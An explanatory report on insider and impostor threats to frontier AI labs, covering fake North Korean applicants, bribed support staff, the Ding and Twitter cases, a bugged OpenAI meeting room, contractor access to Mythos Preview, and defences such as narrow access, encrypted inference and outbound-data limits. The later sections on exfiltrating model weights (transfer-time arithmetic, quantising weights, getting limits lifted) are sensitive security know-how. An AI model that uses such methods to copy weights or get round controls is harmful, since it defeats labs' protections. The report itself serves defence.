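Some workers have also taken data from their employers. In June 2025 the department described a separate scheme that had placed workers at more than 100 companies, including a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Someone overseas used the job at the contractor to open files containing export-controlled technical data. In January 2025 the FBI had warned that some workers, once discovered, were holding their employers' code and data to ransom. An applicant who at first wants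 only a salary can therefore still end up stealing data, and an AI lab would offer both an unusually high salary and unusually valuable secrets.

The security training company KnowBe4 published a detailed account of hiring such a worker in 2024. To fill a software engineering job on its internal AI team, it held four video interviews, confirmed that the applicant's face matched the photograph on the application, and ran a background check. The applicant passed these checks by using a real American's identity and a stock photograph altered with AI, presumably to resemble the person in the interviews.

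KnowBe4 sent the new engineer a laptop, which immediately began loading malware. The company's security team noticed on the evening of 15 July and contacted the engineer, who claimed to be fixing a slow router and then stopped responding. The team cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert. KnowBe4 reported that it lost no data and explained that new employees start with very limited access.

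The interviewers had compared the applicant with a photograph the applicant supplied, which is the same mistake as calling back on a number the caller has just given. The background check vetted the named American but did not establish that the applicant was that person. KnowBe4 caught the worker quickly because of the malware. A worker who only did the job would have given the security team much less to notice, and Chapman's scheme ran for about three years.

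KnowBe4 did not report that anyone had altered the video in its interviews. Live face replacement would be more useful to a worker who reapplies to the same company under a new name, or who uses a stolen identity when the employer can find a photograph of its real owner. The FBI mentioned face-swapping in job interviews in its January 2025 warning. That year the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had built a live false identity for interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer.

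AI can also help an impostor do the job. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without its model Claude, and who used it to pass interviews and keep jobs at large US companies. Models have improved greatly since then, so a technical video interview is now weak evidence that the applicant has the skills. The fraud has also spread to other occupations. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes healthcare and sales workers who use false identities and laptop farms. A lab that carefully checks only its engineers could miss an impostor in sales, who might still have access to internal chat.

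### False applicants at AI labs

Constantin reported that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, wrote that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". This statement describes something that has already happened, whereas such filings are full of things that might go wrong, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. Anthropic did not say in that sentence how many applicants there were, whom they worked for, or whether any were hired.

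Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, or about 90 a month. A frontier lab that attracted one-hundredth as many would receive about 11 a year. If its hiring process had a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, there would be a 69 per cent chance of at least one getting through each year (1 − 0.9¹¹). At 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The one-hundredth figure is a guess, and could be too low for companies that pay some of the highest salaries in the world.

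The most effective check is probably to make new employees come to an office before they receive a laptop or a login. Staff there can check their original identity documents and compare their face with a recording of the interviews. A worker in China or Russia cannot attend, and a stand-in would not match the recording unless they had also done the interviews. Regular office work makes the fraud harder still, because someone working remotely through a laptop farm cannot come in. In 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, and OpenAI asked its staff to come in three days a week.

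A lab's hiring checks can miss contractors, because a supplier often hires them and the lab may never meet them. The lab can require the supplier to run the same checks, but Clorox's dispute with Cognizant over password resets suggests that it should also verify that the supplier does so.

Identity checks catch only people who lie about who they are. A government with many good engineers can encourage one of them to apply to a lab under their own name, with a real degree and references. It can also approach a current employee, who has already passed every hiring check.

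### Contact, favours and payment at Twitter

The clearest public example of a government recruiting technology workers is the Twitter case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials and a go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, persuaded two employees to look up private information about critics of the Saudi government between November 2014 and May 2015. The officials wanted email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and internet addresses, which could help them identify and find the critics. The charges were the first time US prosecutors had publicly accused Saudi Arabia of running agents in the United States, according to the Washington Post report summarised in Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019).

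One of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. His job included meeting influential Saudis, so the first contacts would not have looked suspicious to a colleague. Abouammo received a luxury watch and later cash, some of it through a Lebanese bank account in a relative's name. A gift of this kind makes the employee feel obligated to the recruiter and gives the employee something to hide from the company.

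The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer whose job did not require access to users' personal information, but prosecutors alleged that he had looked up more than 6,000 accounts. These included at least 33 about which the Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests. A government that has trouble getting data through a company's legal department can try to get it from an employee instead.

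When Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah about the searches, he asked Almutairi and others for help, left the country the next day and resigned by e-mail on the way, according to the department. He then found a job in Saudi Arabia where he kept working for the kingdom. A company that suspects an employee of working for a foreign state would do better to talk to the police before confronting the employee.

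In 2022 a jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024. The Supreme Court later agreed to consider where prosecutors could bring the charge of falsifying records, a question that did not concern the foreign-agent count. When the department announced the charges in 2019, it believed that Alzabarah and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia, so no jury has tested the allegations against them.

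### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents overseas to copy customer records. The records covered 69,461 people and included home addresses, images of identity documents and the last digits of social security numbers. The criminals wanted to use them to phone customers while posing as Coinbase, and also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and instead offered $20 million as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The company estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. In December 2025 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad had arrested a former support agent.

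The bribes must have been tiny compared with the damage. Outsourced support agents are among the cheapest insiders to recruit because they earn modest wages, and they can often read large numbers of customer records. A lab's support agents might be able to read account details or even conversations, depending on their access. They could give a caller the personal details that make an impersonation convincing, though they could not copy the model weights.

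Coinbase had caught some of the agents looking at records without a business reason and dismissed them months before the ransom demand, but the criminals already had copies. Although dismissing an insider stops further theft, it cannot retrieve data already passed on. A company that treats each incident as one person's misconduct may also overlook that the same outsider has bribed several people.

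### Linwei Ding and the wish to start a company

Linwei Ding's case is the closest proven precedent for a frontier lab, since Google develops the Gemini models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested*, a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of trade secret theft, and prosecutors alleged he had secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies while employed by Google. Prosecutors later expanded the charges, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

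The files contained research and engineering secrets about the chips and software that Google uses in its AI supercomputers. The case did not concern stolen model weights. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in May 2022. In June 2022 the head of a young Chinese company offered him a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. The indictment does not suggest that this colleague knew about the theft, and the colleague may simply have been doing a small favour.

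The espionage verdict means that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, not that the government recruited him or asked for the files. Ambition seems to explain much of what he did. A foreign agent and an employee planning a start-up may copy the same documents, so a lab's security team that looks only for contact with spies would miss the employee.

### Ideology and threats to relatives

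None of these prosecutions centered on ideology. However, ideological motives are unusually likely in AI because many lab employees have strong opinions about who should control the technology. An employee might leak a model to make it available to everyone, or sabotage a training run to keep anyone from having the model. Neither would need a bribe, so checking bank records would not detect them.

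None of the defendants appears to have acted because someone threatened a relative. The human rights organisation Freedom House has documented governments that threaten people's families at home to silence or control them abroad, and this could also work on an engineer. Anthropic warned investors that its staff might be pressured, but said it had already encountered false applicants.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such threats are rare, because victims have strong reasons to keep quiet. An employee who reports a threat against a relative risks that relative's safety and may also expect to lose access to important work. A lab could make reporting easier by promising in advance to protect the employee's job and salary while it changes their permissions, and to pay for legal help. Some employees would still not report threats, so two-person approval remains necessary for the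 most damaging actions. It also makes threatening an employee less useful, because the attacker would have to control two people.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in one of its San Francisco conference rooms, according to a criminal complaint described by the Associated Press. The company used its own AI models to trace the device, concluded that an employee had planted it a few days earlier, and told the FBI. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

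Alfozan joined OpenAI in 2025 after working at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes him as an engineer on a product team. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has not been convicted, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January.

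The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. According to the complaint, footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. Press accounts differ on what a later video, dated 5 October, shows. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says it shows him planting the recorder, but OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier. The caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says he is looking behind the television where a recorder had been, which fits the dates better.

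Prosecutors said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's reporting. Dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, and many included discussion of possible trade secrets. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. If the recordings cover the whole month but the recorder had been in place for only a few days, somebody must have recorded meetings another way or on earlier occasions.

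The evidence about Saudi Arabia is harder to interpret. Prosecutors say Alfozan corresponded with representatives of the communications ministry and with a member of the royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan appeared to agree. He was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. Prosecutors allege that the Saudi government booked him, his wife and their son on one-way flights to Riyadh on 12 October. The FBI arrested him three days before the flight, and his family left without him.

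All of this would be natural for an agent about to escape, but much of it would also be natural for an engineer about to take a well-paid job at home. Governments that want an AI industry openly recruit their citizens from American companies. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay Alfozan's bond, whatever the amount, which the judge compared to a blank cheque. The Oregonian has reported cases in which Saudi officials paid bail for students accused of ordinary crimes and the students then disappeared. The offer is therefore weaker evidence of espionage than it seems, and better evidence that he might flee.

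In October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, and that more serious charges might follow, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The complaint does not allege espionage, and no public filing appears to allege that Saudi Arabia directed the recording. In the Twitter case, by contrast, the charges named a go-between and described payments and the information that Saudi officials had asked for.

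On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Alfozan was to pay half the bond and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, and on 25 November they asked a judge to revoke the release. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

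OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in a meeting room would capture what executives say there about unpublished results, release dates and negotiations with governments, and network monitoring would not detect it. Whatever the motive turns out to be, the case suggests that an employee could collect research secrets at a frontier lab for weeks without opening a restricted file.

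### What vetting and monitoring can catch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all tightened security around their own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it strictly vets personnel, controls access and monitors for insider risk. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The American Prospect quoted a job advertisement that offered between $180,000 and $230,000 for a specialist to investigate threats to Anthropic's employees, including threats from states that target the AI industry.

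None of the three companies has published how its vetting works or how often it finds anything, so this table uses past cases as a rough test. Its judgments are estimates, except where the companies or prosecutors described what happened.

| Measure | False applicant at KnowBe4 | Bribed agents at Coinbase | Linwei Ding at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check in person | Very probably enough | No use | No use |
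| Background check when hiring | Passed | Probably no use | Probably no use |
| Narrow access | Limited the damage | Would have helped | Might have helped |
| Monitoring of accounts and devices | Worked within half an hour | Worked, but too late | Worked, but too late |

Hiring checks work poorly because people change after they join. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he started copying files, and a background check when he was hired in 2019 could not have found the job offer he received in 2022. Repeating the checks every few years would help a little, mainly by finding debts and undisclosed second jobs.

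Monitoring worked better, though it was often slow. Software can compare what an employee opens with what colleagues in the same job usually open, and alert an investigator to large differences. Alzabarah allegedly looked up thousands of people, which should have stood out because he was an engineer with no need for user data. Ding's downloads were harder to recognise because he had a reason to read many of the files. When Google noticed him uploading documents in December 2023, it questioned him and had him sign a statement that he had deleted them, but he still had copies of many others.

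Separate offices and access rules for meeting rooms work only if a lock or a guard enforces them. OpenAI's conference room was off limits to Alfozan, according to the complaint, but somebody still got a recorder into it. Meta's separate building for its Superintelligence Lab is stricter. It protects researchers from curious colleagues elsewhere in the company, but not from a recruited employee who works inside.

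Experts seem to regard vetting as useful but secondary. Gekker and colleagues include personnel vetting, adapted for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, among the field's priorities, but not among the ten their experts considered most important. Those ten include hardware that protects weights from being copied, whether or not an employee is loyal.

### Privacy and false suspicion

A company that monitors its employees records what they read, whom they message and when they enter a building. Few people object to a log of who opened the model weights, but more object to searches of private messages or social media and to questions about an employee's family, debts or travel. These searches and questions can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or an attempt to form a union, which the company has no legitimate reason to know about.

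When an offence is rare, some innocent people will almost inevitably be suspected of it. Suppose that three of a lab's 3,000 employees are working for an outsider, and that its monitoring flags 80 per cent of such people each year and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 2.4 guilty employees and 30 innocent ones each year, so more than nine in ten of those investigated would be innocent. Checking a suspicious phone call takes only a few minutes for a call-back, but an employee who is wrongly suspected can lose a promotion or a friendship, even if the investigators clear them.

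A lab can reduce the harm by monitoring files and rooms more closely than people. For example, it could log every access to weights but leave ordinary chat unmonitored unless an investigator has a specific reason, approved by someone outside the security team. It should also tell employees what it records. Secret monitoring might catch a few more careless insiders, but staff who discover it may stop volunteering information to the security team, and prompt reports from staff are one of the best defences against impersonation.

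### Nationality and lost talent

Screening by nationality would miss several of these cases. Alzabarah and Alfozan are Saudi citizens and Ding is a Chinese citizen, but Abouammo and Chapman are American, and Coinbase's agents worked for criminals who paid them. It would be least effective against North Korean applicants, because they apply as Americans.

Even if nationality does predict risk, a lab can get the same protection by giving fewer people access, regardless of nationality. Suppose that 20 of the 50 employees in Nevo's example come from countries of concern and each have a 4 per cent chance of leaking the weights, while the other 30 each have a 0.67 per cent chance, which keeps the average at 2 per cent. Removing access for all 20 would reduce the chance of at least one leak from about 64 per cent to about 18 per cent. Limiting access to ten people with an average risk of 2 per cent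 would achieve the same result. The assumed sixfold difference in risk is a large one that favours screening by nationality. If there were no difference, removing access for the 20 would leave the chance of a leak at 45 per cent.

Cutting access from 50 people to ten presumably disrupts the work of the other 40. But a lab can often give them tools that run experiments without letting anyone copy the files, which protects against recruits of every nationality.

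The law sometimes restricts who can see a lab's technology. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people of some nationalities may need government authorisation to see its technology or source code, even inside the United States. Other laws restrict discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules to justify demanding extra documents from permanent residents. A lab therefore has to limit its restrictions to the technology that the rules cover, and cannot use the rules as a general reason for turning people away.

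The loss of talent could be large. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. Suspicion can drive such people away even without a formal ban. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. It ran from December 2021 to March 2022, mostly during the last months of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with such worries may have been more likely to respond, and those who thought about leaving did not necessarily leave. But a lab that drove a talented researcher to a foreign competitor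 would legally hand over much of what it was trying to protect.

Treating employees as probable spies because of their nationality also harms security. It makes them more resentful, and a government that wants to recruit them can exploit that. They will hesitate to report an approach from their home country if they expect the report to end their career. Requiring everyone with access to the weights to report such approaches, whatever their nationality, would avoid singling them out.

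### Whistleblowers

Monitoring software can confuse whistleblowers with spies because both may read documents outside their normal work, copy them and contact outsiders. A lab that investigates every such case might catch a spy, but it might also identify an employee trying to warn a regulator about a dangerous model.

Employees already worry about retaliation. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks from AI, and six withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Legislators have since addressed some of these concerns, but legal protection helps only employees who are willing to come forward, and comprehensive monitoring makes it difficult to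 do so anonymously.

A company has a conflict of interest when it investigates an employee who has criticised its security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company had reprimanded him for sharing with board members a memo that criticised its defences against foreign spies. It later dismissed him for allegedly leaking information, which he disputed. OpenAI denied that raising the concerns had led to his dismissal, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

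A lab could keep most of the benefit of monitoring while exempting some channels from it. Employees could contact a regulator, a lawyer or an independent board member through a system that the security team cannot read, and the lab could forbid its investigators to look for the sources of press reports unless they suspect that somebody has disclosed weights or technical secrets. A spy might use the protected channel as a cover story, but it would be a poor way to steal anything because the lab can limit it to text and approved recipients, and a regulator has no use for the weights.

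## From one deceived employee to model weights or research secrets

An attacker who has fooled, bribed or planted one person at a lab usually has one working account. How useful that account is depends on whose it is and what security controls the lab has put between it and the model weights.

### What each account can reach

Labs keep their staff's access permissions private, with some reason. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs count how many people hold each level of access, but give the figures to regulators in confidence because they could help a malicious insider. This table is therefore an estimate, based on ordinary practice at large software companies and a few incidents at AI labs.

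| Account | Probably within reach at once | Still in the way of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | Internal chat, shared documents, meeting transcripts | Nearly everything, starting with permission to open the files |
| Researcher | The same, plus code, results and unreleased models to run | An interface that runs the model without handing over the files |
| Administrator | Other people's permissions, perhaps the machines that hold weights | A second approver, encryption in hardware, limits on outgoing data |
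| Contractor | Tools for the assigned job, sometimes including unreleased models | The same as for an ordinary employee, if the lab keeps contractors' systems separate |

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. They got in through flaws in other companies' business software and deceived nobody, but a person who had tricked an office worker out of a login could probably have read some of the same material. Much of it would also help with further deception, since a false recruiter who knows what someone earns can make a more convincing offer.

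Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said that the agents never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and attacking a business program instead. Both companies have a reason to slant their accounts, because worry about security brings Cathedral business and can drive away Anthropic's customers. But even Cathedral claims only that its agents found discussions about the models.

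A researcher's account is more dangerous because it can run models that nobody outside the lab has seen. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues write that staff at frontier labs may also use versions without the usual safety filters. An intruder with such an account could use the model to cause harm, or tamper with the data that trains the next one, without copying any weights.

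An administrator's account is valuable mainly because it can give others access. The usual precautions are to have administrators do this work from a separate account, to let the extra permissions expire after a few hours, and to keep the logs where the administrator cannot alter them. An intruder can still misuse the account, but the protected logs make the traces hard to hide.

### The contractor who reached Mythos Preview

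Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to about 40 companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They still had to find the model, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed its location from details of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier taken these details, which were hardly research secrets, from Mercor, an AI training company.

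Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report about one vendor's environment. It gave more detail in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a handful of contract workers at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model. The workers had used models outside their assigned work and had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. They are very probably the people Bloomberg wrote about, since the month, the model and the length of access all match.

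No report suggests that anybody deceived the contractor, so this is a case of misuse by an insider, but an outsider who had phished the same login would have started with the same access. The Next Web also reports that the contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach Anthropic's core networks, and that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic could do this because the group was using a copy on machines that Anthropic could control, and it could not have shut off a copy of the weights that the group had taken elsewhere.

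According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where they rate and test answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its report that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at one of the vendors. If an attacker could try all 50,000 people and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deceiving each one, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. With a group this large, a lab has to assume that attackers control some of the accounts, and it should therefore give every account very little access.

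A forum gained access to Mythos, which shows that getting in was fairly easy at the time. That makes it likelier that a state also got in, but no public evidence shows that one did. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, went too far in arguing that China must already have had access if a random forum did.

### Fewer people, for less time

Far fewer people need access to the weights themselves. Suppose that 50 employees can read them and that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of deceiving each one in a year, independently of the rest. The chance of deceiving at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, the same as in Nevo's example of disloyal employees.

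The length of time employees keep their access affects this result as much as the number of employees who have it. Ten employees who keep their access for five years produce the same 64 per cent chance as 50 who keep it for one. If the 50 each have access for only two weeks a year, their combined exposure falls to about 1.9 person-years and the chance falls to roughly 4 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because an attacker who has taken over an account without being noticed can wait until it is granted access. The lab would do better to require a new passkey signature, on a machine it trusts, each time it grants access.

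An attacker who deceives one of the 50 must still get past other barriers to steal the weights. If each successful deception gave the attacker a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the yearly chance of losing the weights would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If stronger barriers cut that 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the yearly chance would fall to about 1 per cent. Given the results of phishing training, this is probably easier for a lab than making people ten times harder to fool.

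Limiting the number of copies helps for a similar reason. A public model has to be stored on many machines, often in several data centres, and people have to maintain all of them. Delaney and colleagues think a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

### Running a model without being able to copy it

Most people who work with a model need to run it, test it or train it further, and they can do all of this without a copy of the weights. A lab can therefore keep the weights on servers that accept only a short list of requests, none of which returns the weights, such as answering a question, training on a given set of data or measuring the activity in a certain layer. A researcher deceived by someone posing as an executive then has no way to send the model to a supposed partner.

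The interface also leaves much less software to inspect. An engineer with a normal login to a server can run any program on it, so the lab has to trust all of those programs, whereas an interface with a dozen commands is small enough to examine line by line.

Such an interface still lets an impostor use the model, as the contractors used Mythos Preview. Anyone who can ask enough questions can also copy part of the model's ability by training another model to imitate its answers. The lab can slow this copying by limiting how much each account may ask. The interface also makes some research harder, because people who study a model's internal workings want to see its numbers directly. If the lab often grants them exceptions, an attacker will ask for one too.

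An intruder with some technical skill may try to bypass the interface by exploiting a flaw in the software behind it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that machine-learning systems were less secure than most others because the industry was rushing products to market. The programs that labs use for training and monitoring depended on a large amount of other software, some of which came with a warning that it was not meant for secure environments. Usually, nobody audited the chips' firmware (their built-in control software) either. Labs have since spent heavily on security, so this description may be out of date, but it is a good reason not to rely on the interface alone.

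### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects model weights stored on a disk, but to run the model, a server has to decrypt them and load them into memory, where an administrator of the machine could copy them. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent processors, is meant to prevent this.

When a server starts, the processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and computes a fingerprint of the software in it. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A separate key server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved software. The processor encrypts whatever leaves the sealed area, so an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets scrambled data, as does an attacker who has completely taken over the administrator's account.

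As with passkeys, an attacker can get around this protection by deceiving someone who can change the rules. If an engineer adds a harmful program to the approved list because a convincing colleague described it as an urgent repair, the key server will release the key to that program. Changes to the list therefore need approval from two people. This is practical for a finished model that serves customers, because its list rarely changes. But researchers change their code many times a day, and reviewing each version would nearly halt a lab's experiments, so confidential computing suits finished models better than ones still in training.

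Hardware can also leak secrets physically. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that RSA, a common encryption method, multiplies some numbers and squares others, and that the two operations draw different amounts of electricity. Someone who measures the power consumption can work out the secret key within minutes. This technique is well over a decade old, but Nevo considered such leaks a serious concern on cloud servers that several customers share. Exploiting them takes far more expertise than phoning a help desk, so they matter mainly when defending against the states at the top of RAND's security levels.

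### Slowing the data down

The size of model weights is a great advantage for the defender because large files take longer to steal. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Sending a file of *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes 8*S* / *r* seconds, so a 2-terabyte file on a fast line of 10 gigabits per second takes 1.6 × 10¹³ / 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. KnowBe4's security team acted quickly, cutting off its fake engineer about 25 minutes after the first alert. In that time, a thief who began sending the file at the first alert would have taken about 94 per cent of it.

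If the lab allows only 1 gigabyte a day to leave the machines that hold the weights, stealing the same file takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for an estimated 14 months, which would be long enough to take about a fifth of the file. A fifth of the weights would not work as a model, and the lab would probably have replaced the model long before the thief finished.

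An attacker can reduce these figures by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time to 500 days. If the lab limits each account separately, an attacker with ten accounts needs only 50 days. The limit should therefore apply to the total data leaving the protected machines, whoever sends it.

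A limit on total outbound data is hard to set when the same machines answer customers. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights. The lab has to send these answers through a separate exit that carries only text the model has generated. Someone who controlled the software at that exit could hide pieces of the weights among the answers, so it needs especially careful review.

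Network limits don't stop someone from copying data to a portable drive and carrying it out, and a drive smaller than a matchbox can hold 2 terabytes. Blocking the ports on the servers and locking the racks are cheap remedies. Staff also need to be wary of accessories, because an employee who would never plug in a stray memory stick might well borrow a cable. Nevo described a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer wirelessly, but knew of no reported case of its use.

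An attacker blocked by a transfer limit could also try to get it lifted, for example by phoning the network team and posing as a harassed engineer who must move a model to a new data centre by morning. If the team lifted the limit overnight, half an hour at 10 gigabits per second would be enough to send the weights out. The people who can raise the limit therefore need as much protection as the people who can read the weights. The lab can also require several days' notice before raising the limit, as it can for any export of weights.

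The barriers work best in combination. A 256-bit decryption key is only 32 bytes, so no practical limit on outgoing data would stop someone from sending it out. But a thief who has the key still needs the encrypted file, which is as large as the original.

### Why research secrets are harder to protect

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

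How the hacker got in is not public, so the breach cannot be counted as a case of deception. It does show what an intruder can obtain by gaining access to staff conversations. It also shows that the public may not learn of a theft quickly, since more than a year passed before two people with knowledge of the incident spoke to the newspaper. Cathedral's agents reached the same kind of material at Anthropic more than three years later, and in both cases the intruder obtained staff conversations but did not reach the model weights.

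A limit on outgoing data hardly affects material this small. A transcript of an hour's conversation at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes. Sending it would take five seconds under the limit that stretches the transfer of the weights to 2,000 days. Sending a million chat messages of 200 bytes each would take less than five hours. The most valuable part of a new training method might fit on one page, which an employee could photograph or remember.

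Researchers also discuss secrets aloud when they explain their results in meetings, at lunch and on the phone, and no software monitors most of these conversations. The recorder that OpenAI found in a conference room in September 2026 could have captured such discussions without a login. An attacker can also learn secrets by starting a friendly correspondence with a researcher and asking good questions.

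Many people also have to know a lab's research secrets. A lab can run its models with perhaps 50 people able to read the weights, but a method that improves training is of little use until the people who train models have learned it. If 1,000 people know the method, each person's chance of being deceived must be no more than about 0.1 per cent to keep the chance that at least one is deceived near the 64 per cent of the earlier example. At 2 per cent each, somebody would almost certainly give it away. There is also no equivalent of confidential computing for research methods, because a researcher has to understand a method to use it.

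Some secrets leak without an attacker. Fortune learned of Mythos because a security lapse had left details of it in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Employees also change jobs, and California, where many of the labs are based, generally does not enforce agreements that forbid them to join a competitor. Even without taking documents, they remember which experiments failed.

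The volume of internal chat used to give some protection, because an intruder had to find the few useful messages among millions. A language model can now sort such an archive in hours. However, research secrets lose their value quickly, since a method is worth stealing only until rivals discover it themselves or somebody publishes it. A thief also needs chips and engineers to use the method.

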